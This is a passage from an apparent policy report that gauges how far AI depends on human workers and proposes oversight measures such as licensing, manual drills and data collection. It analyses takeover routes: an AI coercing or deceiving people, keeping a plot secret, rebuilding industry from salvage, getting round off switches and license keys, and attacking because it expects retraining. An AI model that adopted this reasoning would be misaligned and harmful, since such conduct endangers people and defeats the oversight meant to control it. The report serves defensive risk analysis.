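Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses Stalin to argue that an AI could rule people without being able to replace them. Like every dictator, Stalin needed other people's labor, and millions of miners, farmers and railway workers kept working for him even though many had good reason to want him gone. Byrnes thinks a very capable AI could quickly earn or steal a lot of money, then get people to do what it wanted by hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening or tricking them. A critic who debated him online agreed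 that an AI might take power this way, but pointed out that Stalin spent years building alliances and took over a state that already worked. An AI that followed Stalin's example might also need years, which would give people a chance to notice.

Hiring is probably the easiest of these methods, since workers seldom check who is ultimately paying them. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for tasks such as collecting a package or inspecting a storefront, says it has more than 787,000 profiles, but that figure doesn't measure completed jobs. Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, reports that the platform works but that its figures don't match the unsettling idea behind it. These errands are also much simpler than repairing a lithography machine.

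AI Impacts doubts that an AI could persuade or enslave everyone it needed. The people with the necessary skills live all over the world and probably hold very different beliefs, so controlling them all would be much harder than controlling a small, carefully chosen group. Byrnes's critic adds that a takeover violent enough to disempower humanity would probably also stop the trade that keeps chip factories supplied. An AI that still needed these workers and supplies would do better to take power quietly and keep paying everyone.

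An AI's chance of doing this in secret depends heavily on how many people it needs. Suppose each person who knows about the plan has a 0.1% chance of exposing it each year. With 100 people, the secret has a 90% chance of lasting the year. With 1,000 people the chance is 37%, and with 10,000 it is less than 0.01%. This supports Cotra's view that the danger changes once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers. But the calculation counts only people who know about the plan. It leaves out workers who couldn't expose it, such as a technician who thinks she is fixing pumps for an ordinary company.

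The size of the required workforce is therefore still useful for judging this kind of takeover. While it is in the tens of millions, an AI would have to control governments or large companies, and people would have many opportunities to resist. If it fell to a few hundred, a secret group might be enough. But we can't tell from the size of the workforce whether an AI already has that kind of control over the people it needs.

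### An AI in control need not hurry

In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, criticized RAND's extinction study for overlooking how people usually seize power. RAND had asked whether an AI could kill everyone, and the Observatory replied that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. It gave the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or about 0.01%. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method, however slow, because nobody could stop it.

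The 0.01% figure makes the conquest look easier than it was, because Germany had been invading for four days before it bombed Rotterdam and had an army ready to occupy the country. The Observatory also admits that its scenario is speculative. But its main point doesn't depend on the Dutch example and is a serious problem for the gauge. RAND found that an AI would have to be able to operate without people to finish killing them. This is still true if the AI takes control first, but it would not need that ability until much later. Cotra similarly says that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure for them.

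In that case, the gauge would correctly show the required workforce falling, but only after people had lost the power to respond.

RAND's defenders could fairly reply that the study was about extinction, not loss of control. They could also say that an AI that still needs millions of workers is in a weak position, since those workers can strike. Samsung's employees cut chip production within one night. But strikers have to coordinate, which would be much harder if the AI controlled their communications and pay. Cotra concludes that nobody should wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI before putting alignment and control measures in place, and this seems right even if her forecasts are far too early.

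### Rebuilding from what is left

An AI might also kill everyone before it could run the production chain, and then slowly rebuild the chain from what people left behind. Byrnes defends this possibility with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a single chip and has a solar panel and remote control of two robots.

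The robots look for more chips and solar panels, and each new pair lets the AI run another copy of itself. They also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another. Many homes have GPUs, and data centers have far more. Byrnes says that solar panels can last 30 years and GPUs for decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. Crude robots could be enough, since students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can cook a meal under remote control. Restarting chip production would take a long time, but the AI would have no competitors and no deadline.

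He also thinks a chip industry could be much simpler than today's, which companies designed to keep costs low. An AI could draw circuit patterns with electron beams instead of using ASML's most advanced lithography machines. Electron-beam machines are easier to build, but they are so slow that no company would fill square kilometers of warehouses with them, though an AI whose only goal was survival might.

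Byrnes's critic replied that chips and robots depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months. The power grid would fail within days, leaving the AI without electricity to build anything. He guessed that rebuilding would take at least 300 to 3,000 years, because the AI would have little computing power and people have already used up the most accessible resources. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. The critic said he had missed this, and agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chain, though painfully and slowly.

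So the grid is a weak objection to this scenario, and wear is a better one. A population of robots grows only if each robot builds, on average, more than one working replacement before it breaks down for good. If a robot takes two years to build another and lasts three years, it builds 1.5 replacements and the population grows. But robots made from scrap may be less precise and less durable than the originals. If they lasted only 18 months, each would build 0.75 replacements and the population would die out.

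The speed of growth also matters because the salvaged equipment is aging. Growing from two robots to a million takes about 19 doublings, which would take less than ten years at six months per doubling but 38 years at two years per doubling. Many of the solar panels would have failed by then. An AI that started with 1,000 robots would need only ten doublings, or 20 years at the slower rate.

Byrnes and AI Impacts disagree about how long GPUs last. Meta's training log, which recorded 419 interruptions on 16,384 GPUs in 54 days, allows a rough check. Even if every interruption had destroyed a GPU, which is far too pessimistic, Meta would have lost GPUs at a rate of about 17% a year. If that rate stayed constant, about 18% would still work after ten years. Older GPUs may fail more often, but an AI could also run them less hard than Meta did. Byrnes is probably right that a useful number would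 last longer than AI Impacts' five to seven years.

Whether the surviving chips are enough depends on how much computing a capable AI needs. Byrnes assumes that an AI of human ability needs about one chip. If people left behind 10 million data-center chips and 18% of them still worked after ten years, those chips could run 1.8 million such AIs, but only 180 if each AI needed 10,000 chips. An AI that could control only a handful of robots might never repair things as fast as they broke.

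The gauge doesn't account for the salvage argument. The required workforce and unattended running time measure how well the present AI population could survive, but the AI in Byrnes's scenario needs only a tiny remnant of it. Even if every large data center shut down within five days, a single AI with two robots might still rebuild. This would be extremely risky, though, and an AI that could wait until it had its own industry would have much better odds.

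A more direct test would be to give an AI a few robots and a pile of discarded machinery, and see whether it could build another working robot with no new parts and no human help. Today's robots would almost certainly fail, since assembling unfamiliar furniture was still at the research stage in February 2026. If they ever passed, the need for a large human workforce would be much less reassuring.

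### Shortcuts around factories

All the sector readings assume that AI will keep running on chips from fabs. In Cotra and Lee, Cotra says AI might skip robots and develop a more energy-efficient technology inspired by biology. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data center directing people and robots in laboratory research that eventually produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her own essay, she suggests AIs might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which could multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

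Algae are microscopic, run on sunlight and copy themselves, so machines broadly like them are clearly possible. Byrnes similarly argues that since brains exist, it must be possible to grow something that computes like a brain from ordinary raw materials. Neither example shows how long an AI would need to design such a machine.

Lee thinks sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but that it could take decades and an entirely different kind of technology. He compares the problem to flight. Airplanes outperform birds in some respects, but engineers are still far from building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra thinks a very low probability for the biological route is hard to justify. They disagree about how quickly AI systems far more intelligent than the best human experts could discover radically new technology.

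Experiments take time even for a very intelligent researcher. If a design needed 200 rounds of testing, each taking a week and depending on the last, the work would take almost four years, and extra laboratories wouldn't help much. But a better researcher needs fewer rounds. If AI needed only 20, the work would take less than five months. Lee's timeline of decades therefore requires either that intelligence can't replace most of the experiments or that each one takes much longer than a week.

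The gauge would give no warning of this route, because staffing at mines and fabs might not change. The Observatory objected that RAND's team gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. The gauge has a similar limitation, since it covers only the industries that support AI now.

### An AI that would accept the risk

Dependence on people doesn't deter an AI that has no interest in surviving. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources, but this reply is weaker if a person deliberately gives the AI the goal of killing everyone.

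Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely hard to carry out. The AI would also have to outlast the survivors, so the gauge is still useful here if it includes how long the AI's infrastructure can run unattended. An AI whose data centers would stop within days without human workers would probably fail to cause extinction.

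An AI might instead want to survive but overestimate its skills. For this to end in extinction, it would have to be right about how to kill everyone but wrong about how to maintain its hardware. That combination is quite plausible, because an AI that had learned everything in print might not realize how much chip engineers know but have never written down. Good robot hands wouldn't solve this, as AI Impacts points out, since most people have capable hands and still need years to learn a trade.

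The AI could also understand the risk and decide to take it. Let r be its estimate of the chance that it could kill everyone and then rebuild, and w its estimate of the chance that it would eventually get what it wants by waiting. If it cares only about reaching its goal, it does better to attack whenever r is greater than w. An AI that expected its developers to retrain it next month, or a rival AI to overtake it, might put w at 5%. It would then attack even if r were only 10%. The gauge helps to estimate r but not w, so the same reading could be safe with one AI and dangerous with another.

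AI Impacts' argument that an AI would avoid gambling on untested skills is strongest for an AI that can wait. An AI with little time left might still prefer hiding, or bargaining with its developers, to an attack with a 10% chance of success. But the need for a large workforce does not by itself rule out an attack.

### Automation that gives AI no power

The gauge can also raise false alarms. Rio Tinto's driverless trains move iron ore with fewer people, but staff in Perth still set the routes, and the software can only drive trains. Hydroelectric plants ran unattended long before modern AI. If a country automated most of its mines and power plants with software like this, the gauge would rise a great deal, but no AI system would be able to use the machines for its own ends.

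A count of machines also doesn't show who controls them. The 5,684 autonomous haul trucks that GlobalData counted in July 2026 belong to many mining companies and use several manufacturers' systems, so no company or AI can command all of them. If a single AI ran them all, the count would be the same but the danger would be much greater.

Simple software can't plan a takeover, but a capable AI might gain control of the computers that run it. Dividing the machines among fifty owners also provides little protection if the owners all use the same AI model to manage them, or if different companies' AIs cooperate. Competition could even slow people's response, since a company that switched off its machines would lose business to those that didn't.

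Automation can also be dangerous while people control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that rapid AI progress could create. A government that needs few workers and soldiers has less to fear from strikes and mutinies. Such an autocracy would be a takeover by people rather than by AI, so a rise in automation would be a false alarm about AI takeover but not about takeover in general.

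### Who commands the machines, and who can stop them

To separate dangerous automation from the rest, observers need to know who can give the machines new instructions. A good measure would be the largest number of machines that any one person, company or AI system could redirect without someone else's approval. Suppose 50 companies own 2,000 robots each, but one supplier can change the software on all of them remotely. The measure would be 100,000, not 2,000. An AI that gained control of the supplier's systems could command every robot, even though the ownership records would still list 50 separate fleets.

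Human approval can also be a formality. If an AI proposes 10,000 maintenance orders a day and one manager approves them all, she has the legal power to reject them but can't use it in practice. It would help to record how often people reject or change the AI's instructions, and whether the machines then follow those decisions.

People also need to be able to stop the machines, and large AI sites are relatively easy to find and disconnect. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* points out that people can copy a model and smuggle chips, but can't easily move a site that uses hundreds of megawatts, because it needs land, cooling, transformers, a grid connection and often permission from several regulators. The essay argues that energy controls might still work when software or chip controls fail, because they would tend to fail for different reasons. Energy controls would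 be much less useful against a site with its own power plant, or against an AI that needed very little computing.

People may leave a working off switch unused because they need the machines. Cotra's definition of parity compares the output a sector would lose without AI with the output it would lose without people. The first loss is also what the sector would give up by switching the AI off. Officials could shut down the AI on a suspicion if a region's food distribution would fall by 10% without it, but if the drop would be 90%, they would probably wait for proof, and by then it might be too late. The gauge should therefore show the loss without AI next to the loss without people.

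The cost of stopping the automation also depends on whether people still know how to do the work. Operators could test this by switching off the automation for a day and running the site by hand. That day's output would be a better guide to that cost than any written emergency plan.

### Routes to takeover compared

Some warning signs would come from AI systems themselves rather than from industry. Cotra suggests asking how a misaligned AI would eventually become self-sufficient, because a model that tried to take over in the near future would be working toward that, and people could watch for steps in that direction. Unauthorized copies of a model or unexplained payments would show up in the records of AI companies and banks long before mining employment changed. Recent government frameworks that address loss of control include California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of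 practice for general-purpose AI (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025).

The table gives a rough judgment of how well the gauge would work for each route. "Early" means the reading would probably change while people still had time to respond. "Late" means little or no time would remain.

| Route | Lethal? | Speed | Would the gauge warn? | Better signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI builds a self-sufficient industry, then kills everyone | Yes | Gradual, then sudden | Early if automation takes decades; late if it takes a few years | How many machines one AI can command; whether people can still stop them |
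| People hand more and more decisions to AI until they can't take them back | No | Gradual | Not at all, because people may keep their physical jobs | How often people overrule AI, and whether the decision holds |
| AI seizes power through people it pays, deceives or coerces | Not necessarily | Sudden | Late, once a small group of workers would be enough | Unauthorized copies of models; unexplained money or computing; tests of AI persuasion |
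| AI takes control first, has people automate industry, then kills them | Yes | Gradual | Late, because control is already lost when the reading changes | The same signs as for a takeover through people |
| AI kills everyone and rebuilds from salvage | Yes | Sudden | Not at all, unless the gauge includes salvage tests | Robots that can build robots from scrap; how little computing a capable AI needs |
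| AI uses biotechnology or nanotechnology to replace factories | Yes | Sudden | Not at all | AI's ability to design biological systems; laboratories that AI directs with little supervision |
| AI kills everyone without caring whether it survives | Yes | Sudden | Late, and only through unattended running time | Tests of AI's goals; protection against engineered diseases |
| AI overestimates its skills, or attacks because it expects to be replaced | Yes | Sudden | Not at all | Tests of how well AI judges its own abilities; signs that it resists retraining |

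## Using the readings in policy

Companies already hold most of the data needed to gauge how much AI depends on people, and few of them have reason to publish it. Before a government could use such a gauge, it would have to decide who should collect the data and how much the public should see. It would also have to decide, preferably in advance, how to respond when a reading changes.

### Who should collect the data

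Some surveys already collect figures close to the headcounts. Large American utilities file a yearly report with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that lists each big steam-driven power plant's average number of employees and the electricity it generated, so anyone can calculate employees per terawatt-hour for those plants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts semiconductor processing technicians separately from engineers, which gives part of the breakdown by skill. MSHA publishes the hours worked at each American mine. The Census Bureau and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, have both asked companies about their use of robots.

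But none of these surveys can distinguish a plant that needs its remaining workers from one that merely finds them convenient. The outage reports that North American power companies file come closer. The companies report generator outages and their causes to NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC publishes totals but keeps each plant's figures confidential. It could add one question about how many hours of human work, on site or remote, it took to end each outage. The answers would show how many breakdowns machines can end without human help.

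Industry regulators understand the equipment and can inspect it, but each sees only its own sector. A statistical agency could combine data across sectors, and companies may answer it more candidly because US law bars it from using their answers against them. The same law would prevent it from passing a plant's answers to a regulator who wanted to restrict the plant. A statistical agency could therefore compile the national total, but regulators would need their own data for rules on particular sites.

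The US Department of Energy might be able to monitor both AI systems and industrial automation. The Office of Sen. Blackburn describes a proposed program in which the department would evaluate advanced AI systems and collect data on incidents such as loss of control. In a related Senate bill, S. 2938, such incidents include threats to critical infrastructure, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarizes bills. The department already includes the agency that publishes statistics on American power plants, so it could compare the behavior of AI systems with the staffing of the plants they might control.

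However, no American agency can compel a chip factory in Taiwan to answer. The closest model for an international body is probably the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 after an embargo. It now counts the world's energy workers. Creating a similar agency for AI could take years. In the meantime, a research group could publish a yearly estimate from public data and revise its methods faster than a government could.

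### Public or confidential

Cotra has argued for public disclosure, though she was talking about AI companies' internal data. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said companies should ideally report their best internal test scores every three months, not only when they release a product. She would also like to know what share of code changes AI both wrote and reviewed, and whether a model has ever lied about something important and covered up the logs.

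Companies already publish some figures of this kind. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision. The figure was 1% five months earlier.

More detailed numbers are sensitive, because fast progress attracts imitators and slow progress worries investors. A third party could publish only an industry total, but Cotra points out that there are so few leading companies that people could guess whose data was whose. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* describes another option: a government agency could collect the data confidentially, much as a central bank does from financial institutions.

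Cotra thinks this would be better than nothing, but she doubts that an agency with 10 or even 50 people on the task could interpret the data quickly enough, because researchers are still working out which indicators matter. She also doubts that people would listen to its warnings. She compares raising the alarm about AI to raising it about COVID-19, which took a society-wide conversation. If the data were public, well-known skeptics could examine it and change their minds openly.

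Most of her argument also applies to factories and utilities. Very few people understand both chip fabs and AI risk, so an agency would need outside help at least as much. Companies would also dispute any reading that led to costly rules, and outsiders could not judge the dispute without seeing the figures. Keeping the data anonymous is just as hard for leading fabs, since only a few companies make the most advanced processors, but much easier for power plants, because the United States has thousands of them.

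The main difference between publishing these readings and publishing an AI company's test scores is security. The test scores are mostly useful to competitors, but a saboteur could use a list of substations that can't run for a day without a technician. In 2014 The Wall Street Journal reported a federal analysis finding that the loss of nine key substations could black out most of the United States, and officials condemned the disclosure. A misaligned AI could also use such a list to see which jobs it still had to automate, though an AI capable of automating them could probably work out most of the list itself.

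It seems best to publish trends but keep locations confidential. The public needs to know whether human repair hours per terawatt-hour fell by 30% last year, but not which substations still need the most repairs. Vetted researchers could study the site data under secure conditions, as they already do with the Census Bureau's confidential business records. This would largely address Cotra's concern about understaffed agencies. It would help public debate less, because skeptics without access would have to trust the researchers who had it.

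### What a reading should trigger

A change in the readings could have an innocent explanation, so the initial response should be modest. Jackson considers a similar problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asking how to tell AI that builds better AI apart from routine AI development, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. For industrial automation, the need for stronger safeguards depends less on how many workers machines have replaced than on who controls those machines.

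One possible set of responses, from the cheapest to the most expensive, is:

| Reading | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing per unit of output falls unusually fast in one sector | Study whether automation, higher prices or fuller use of capacity caused the fall | Some researchers' time |
| Staffing falls in several sectors at once, or robots start doing unfamiliar repairs | Audit who can command the machines, and test whether people can run the sites without AI | A few days of reduced output |
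| The required workforce falls below a level agreed in advance | Require licenses, independent off switches and limits on how many machines one AI can command | Continuing costs for every operator |
| The required workforce keeps falling and the safeguards fail their audits | Limit further automation of essential steps | Large losses of output, and more dangerous work for people |

Cotra mainly proposes responding to a warning by redirecting AI systems from AI research to work that protects people from later systems. The warning she had in mind was evidence that AI had fully or almost fully automated research at the leading AI company, which might leave only 6 to 18 months before radical superintelligence. The same AI systems could help plant operators look for ways an AI could bypass their off switches, or write procedures for running a plant by hand. People would still have to check the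 work, because a misaligned AI could leave the weaknesses in place.

### A threshold agreed in advance

Agreeing on a threshold early may also help people who disagree about AI support the same rule. Cotra observes that people who want faster AI progress often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to reduce that to 35 years. People who fear a catastrophe may expect the change to take about a year, and want to stretch it to ten years. If the first group's forecast is right, a rule that takes effect only when automation becomes very fast would do little to slow the progress they want.

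They would still have to agree on the measurement. Cotra says it is hard to find indicators that come early enough to act on but that skeptics can't dismiss as unrealistic. She is enthusiastic about a Forecasting Research Institute panel in which experts and skilled forecasters predict specific developments so that others can later check who was right. The panel could also ask skeptics which staffing figures would change their minds.

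The International Energy Agency's founding treaty set such a threshold. Members agreed in advance to restrain demand and share oil if supplies fell by at least 7%. That threshold was too high for the 1979 crisis, when the Iranian revolution disrupted exports. The shortage stayed below 7% for the group as a whole, but the price of oil more than doubled.

For AI, the right threshold depends on how long the response takes and how fast the required workforce is falling:

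threshold = danger level × 2^(response time / halving time)

Suppose the danger level is 10,000 people, because a secret group of about that size might be able to keep the AI production chain running. New safeguards take three years to put in place, and the statistics come out a year late, so the response time is four years. The halving times below come from the earlier comparison of Cotra's and Lee's forecasts.

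| Forecast | Halving time | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's median of 50 years, with a steady fall | 3.5 years | 22,000 people |
| Ten years, with a steady fall | 0.7 years | 530,000 people |
| Ten years, with the fall starting after five | 4 months | 41 million people |

If the present workforce is 20 million, the last threshold is about twice that, so a government that waited for any fall in the workforce would already be too late. It would need a different trigger, such as robots completing unfamiliar repairs or AI doing most AI research. Anthropic's figure rose from 1% to 26% in five months, so such a measure can change quickly.

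For the two steady forecasts, 2 million people would be a reasonable threshold. At a halving time of 0.7 years, the workforce would take more than five years to fall from 2 million to 10,000, which leaves over a year to spare. A tenth of the starting estimate would be a better threshold, because the estimates in this report range from 3 million to 38 million. Statisticians could measure a tenfold fall with one consistent method even if they disagreed about the exact number of people.

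The harm from acting too early or too late also matters. To compare the two, suppose, for illustration, that there is a 25% chance that automation will be fast. Licensing AI control of critical plants costs $10 billion a year and lowers the chance of a takeover by 0.1 percentage points if automation is fast, but not at all if it is slow. Suppose also that a takeover is as bad as losing ten years of world output, or about $1,200 trillion, which is probably far too low.

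The expected benefit of licensing is then 25% × 0.1% × $1,200 trillion, or $300 billion. If automation is fast, the licenses cost $50 billion over five years. If it is slow, the government has acted 20 years too early and wasted $200 billion. The expected cost is about $160 billion, so licensing is worthwhile even though it will probably prove premature.

Slowing automation might instead cost $500 billion a year, with an expected cost of about $8 trillion over the same periods. To justify that cost, it would have to lower the chance of takeover by at least 2.7 percentage points in the fast case. On these numbers, a government should start licensing before any threshold is reached and use the threshold to decide when to consider more expensive measures. This conclusion depends heavily on how much each measure reduces the risk, which nobody knows.

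### Options for preserving human roles

Some policies would make it harder for an AI to manage without people. Others, such as training crews to run plants by hand, would make it easier for people to manage without AI. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies by opening circuit breakers remotely. The companies restored power within about six hours, largely by sending crews to close the breakers by hand. A utility without such crews might have taken much longer. Partly because of this attack, the US Congress set up a research program in 2019 on protecting the grid with physical and nondigital controls.

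Practice drills would be fairly cheap at most power plants. Even if a plant produced nothing on the one day a year it ran by hand, it would lose only 0.3% of its annual output. Drills would be harder in a chip fab, where an interruption can ruin wafers that took months to process. The larger cost would be paying enough trained people for the rest of the year, when the plant didn't need them.

Rules that reserve essential industrial steps for people are meant to keep AI dependent on them. Coefficient Giving asks whether people can strengthen that dependence, and whether regulation or supply chain problems could delay the use of new AI abilities in industries such as chipmaking. These questions are closely related because a law makes AI depend on people only if it affects which machines are installed.

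Suppose the law allows only technicians to replace the pumps in a fab, but the fab already owns robots that could do it. An AI that had just killed the technicians would ignore the law and use the robots. If the law had instead barred the fab from installing such robots, the AI would first have to build them, and the fab might fail before they were ready.

Some researchers have proposed a technical form of dependence, in which AI chips stop working unless an authority regularly renews a digital license. If an AI killed everyone, its chips would then stop working within months, even if it could run the power grid. But it might steal the licensing key, deceive the people who renew the licenses, or make new chips without the license requirement.

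The answer to Coefficient Giving's question is therefore probably yes, for a while. In Mohseni's bargaining example, an AI has a reason to share with people until it can produce 80% of its full output alone. A measure that cut the share it can produce alone from 90% to 50% would restore that reason. It would also give the AI a stronger reason to control the people it still needed. If only three people could renew the licenses, an AI would have to bribe or threaten only those three. Steps reserved for people give more protection when thousands of people in many places do them.

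Licensing AI control of critical plants addresses more directly who commands the machines. To get a license, an operator might have to prove that people can stop the AI, and that no AI system or software supplier can redirect more than a certain number of machines without approval. US nuclear plants already need licensed people at the controls. But AI suppliers update their software often, and the regulator would have to review every important update, or the license would soon describe a system the plant no longer used.

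Governments could also slow automation as a whole. In 2017, South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax. The country still has the highest robot density in the world, so a small tax change is unlikely to be enough. A bill Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. That would slow AI's growth, but the existing data centers would need just as many people as before if the fabs and power plants kept automating.

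| Option | Effect if it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained crews and manual operation | People can switch the AI off at a lower cost | Skills decline between drills; an AI still needs people no more than before |
| Reserved steps | An AI loses more if it kills or alienates people | Fails if machines that can do the step are already there |
| Licenses for AI control | No AI can command too many machines, and people can stop them | Approval can become a formality |
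| Slower automation | People have more time to respond | Expensive, and companies can move abroad |

Licensing combined with regular manual drills looks like the best place to start. Both would still be useful if the takeover argument were wrong, because they also protect plants against hackers and ordinary software faults.

### Objections to keeping people in the work

Keeping people in industrial jobs can get them killed. Roughly 30 to 40 people die in American mines in a typical year, and automating the driving in pits keeps people away from heavy machinery. Automation can also prevent accidents at power plants and make electricity cheaper. A government that wanted to reserve work for people should therefore choose safe tasks, such as approving a restart from a control room, though these may also be the easiest tasks for a capable AI to take over.

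Binder doubts that regulation could hold back machine industry everywhere. If such industry doubled every year, a country that waited five years to start would have one thirty-second as much of it as a country that started immediately. Even a modest saving might be enough to persuade a company to build a new factory abroad.

This is a strong objection to slowing automation in one country. It is weaker for the AI production chain, at least for now, because that chain depends on ASML in the Netherlands and a few chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. If the governments of those countries agreed on a rule, it would be hard to avoid for several years. But strict rules would also encourage other countries to build their own equipment.

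International agreement would be difficult. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and again described its development as a race. Licensing power plants would be harder to avoid by relocating, since a plant has to stay fairly near its customers.

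Rules that require human workers could also create false security by distorting the indicator. If a law required one operator for each automated crane, the number of operators would stay the same even after the cranes could run without them. Statisticians should count legally mandated workers in the required workforce only if the site would stop without them. Otherwise a government could mistake the effects of its own rule for evidence that AI still depended on people.

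### Rules and proposals in late 2026

Several existing rules keep people involved in automated work, but for reasons such as jobs and safety rather than takeover risk. The contract that covers dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts until 2030 forbids equipment that works without any human interaction, and it requires employers to agree on staffing with the union before they introduce semi-automated equipment. Of these rules, the contract comes closest to reserving work for people, though a crane that can run by itself still counts as independent if an operator only watches it.

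From January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to have a function that lets a supervisor stop them remotely. The EU's AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas and water supply as high-risk. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the people overseeing these systems must be able to override or stop them. Both requirements could help people regain control of a machine, but neither depends on how much of the supply chain could run without people.

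The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the most ambitious proposal in Congress. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

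It would also ban any system that shows one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) lists two of them, the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. These five are software capabilities, and an AI could have all of them without being able to do physical work such as replacing a pump.

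The bill's definition of superintelligence comes closer to physical self-sufficiency, because it includes any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. If RAND's study is right, an AI that can't keep operating without people can't destroy humanity. Data on AI's dependence on people might therefore help show whether a system meets that part of the definition. The data would be much less relevant to disempowerment, which an AI might achieve while still relying on human workers. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example.

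Reason's criticism is also useful to anyone drafting a threshold for industrial automation. The magazine points out that the sponsors said today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. An immediate ban may be the sponsors' aim, but a threshold meant to show when conditions change can't give advance warning if systems have already crossed it. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is also open to dispute, and courts will argue about a threshold that has no number.

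AI companies' safety frameworks also concentrate on software. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and listed autonomous replication as a subject for further research. Autonomous replication usually means that a model copies itself to other computers and gets the money to keep running there. Such a model could operate without its developer's permission, but would still need people to run the power grid and make its chips.

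The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the ability to control physical systems among the capabilities developers should consider when looking for serious risks. This ability is an important part of self-sufficiency, but a developer could assess it with a single robot arm in a laboratory. To assess self-sufficiency, the developer would also need to know how many robots exist, who maintains them and where their parts come from. Most AI companies don't have this information, which is another reason for a government to collect it.

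Governments are paying to speed up automation. In 2023 China's industry ministry called for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025, and since 2017 the US Defense Department has supported an institute that helps manufacturers adopt robots. Governments could get better data simply by requiring companies that receive public money for robots or chip factories to report their repair hours, remote assistance and minimum crew sizes. Large applicants for American chip-factory grants already had to submit plans for recruiting and training workers.
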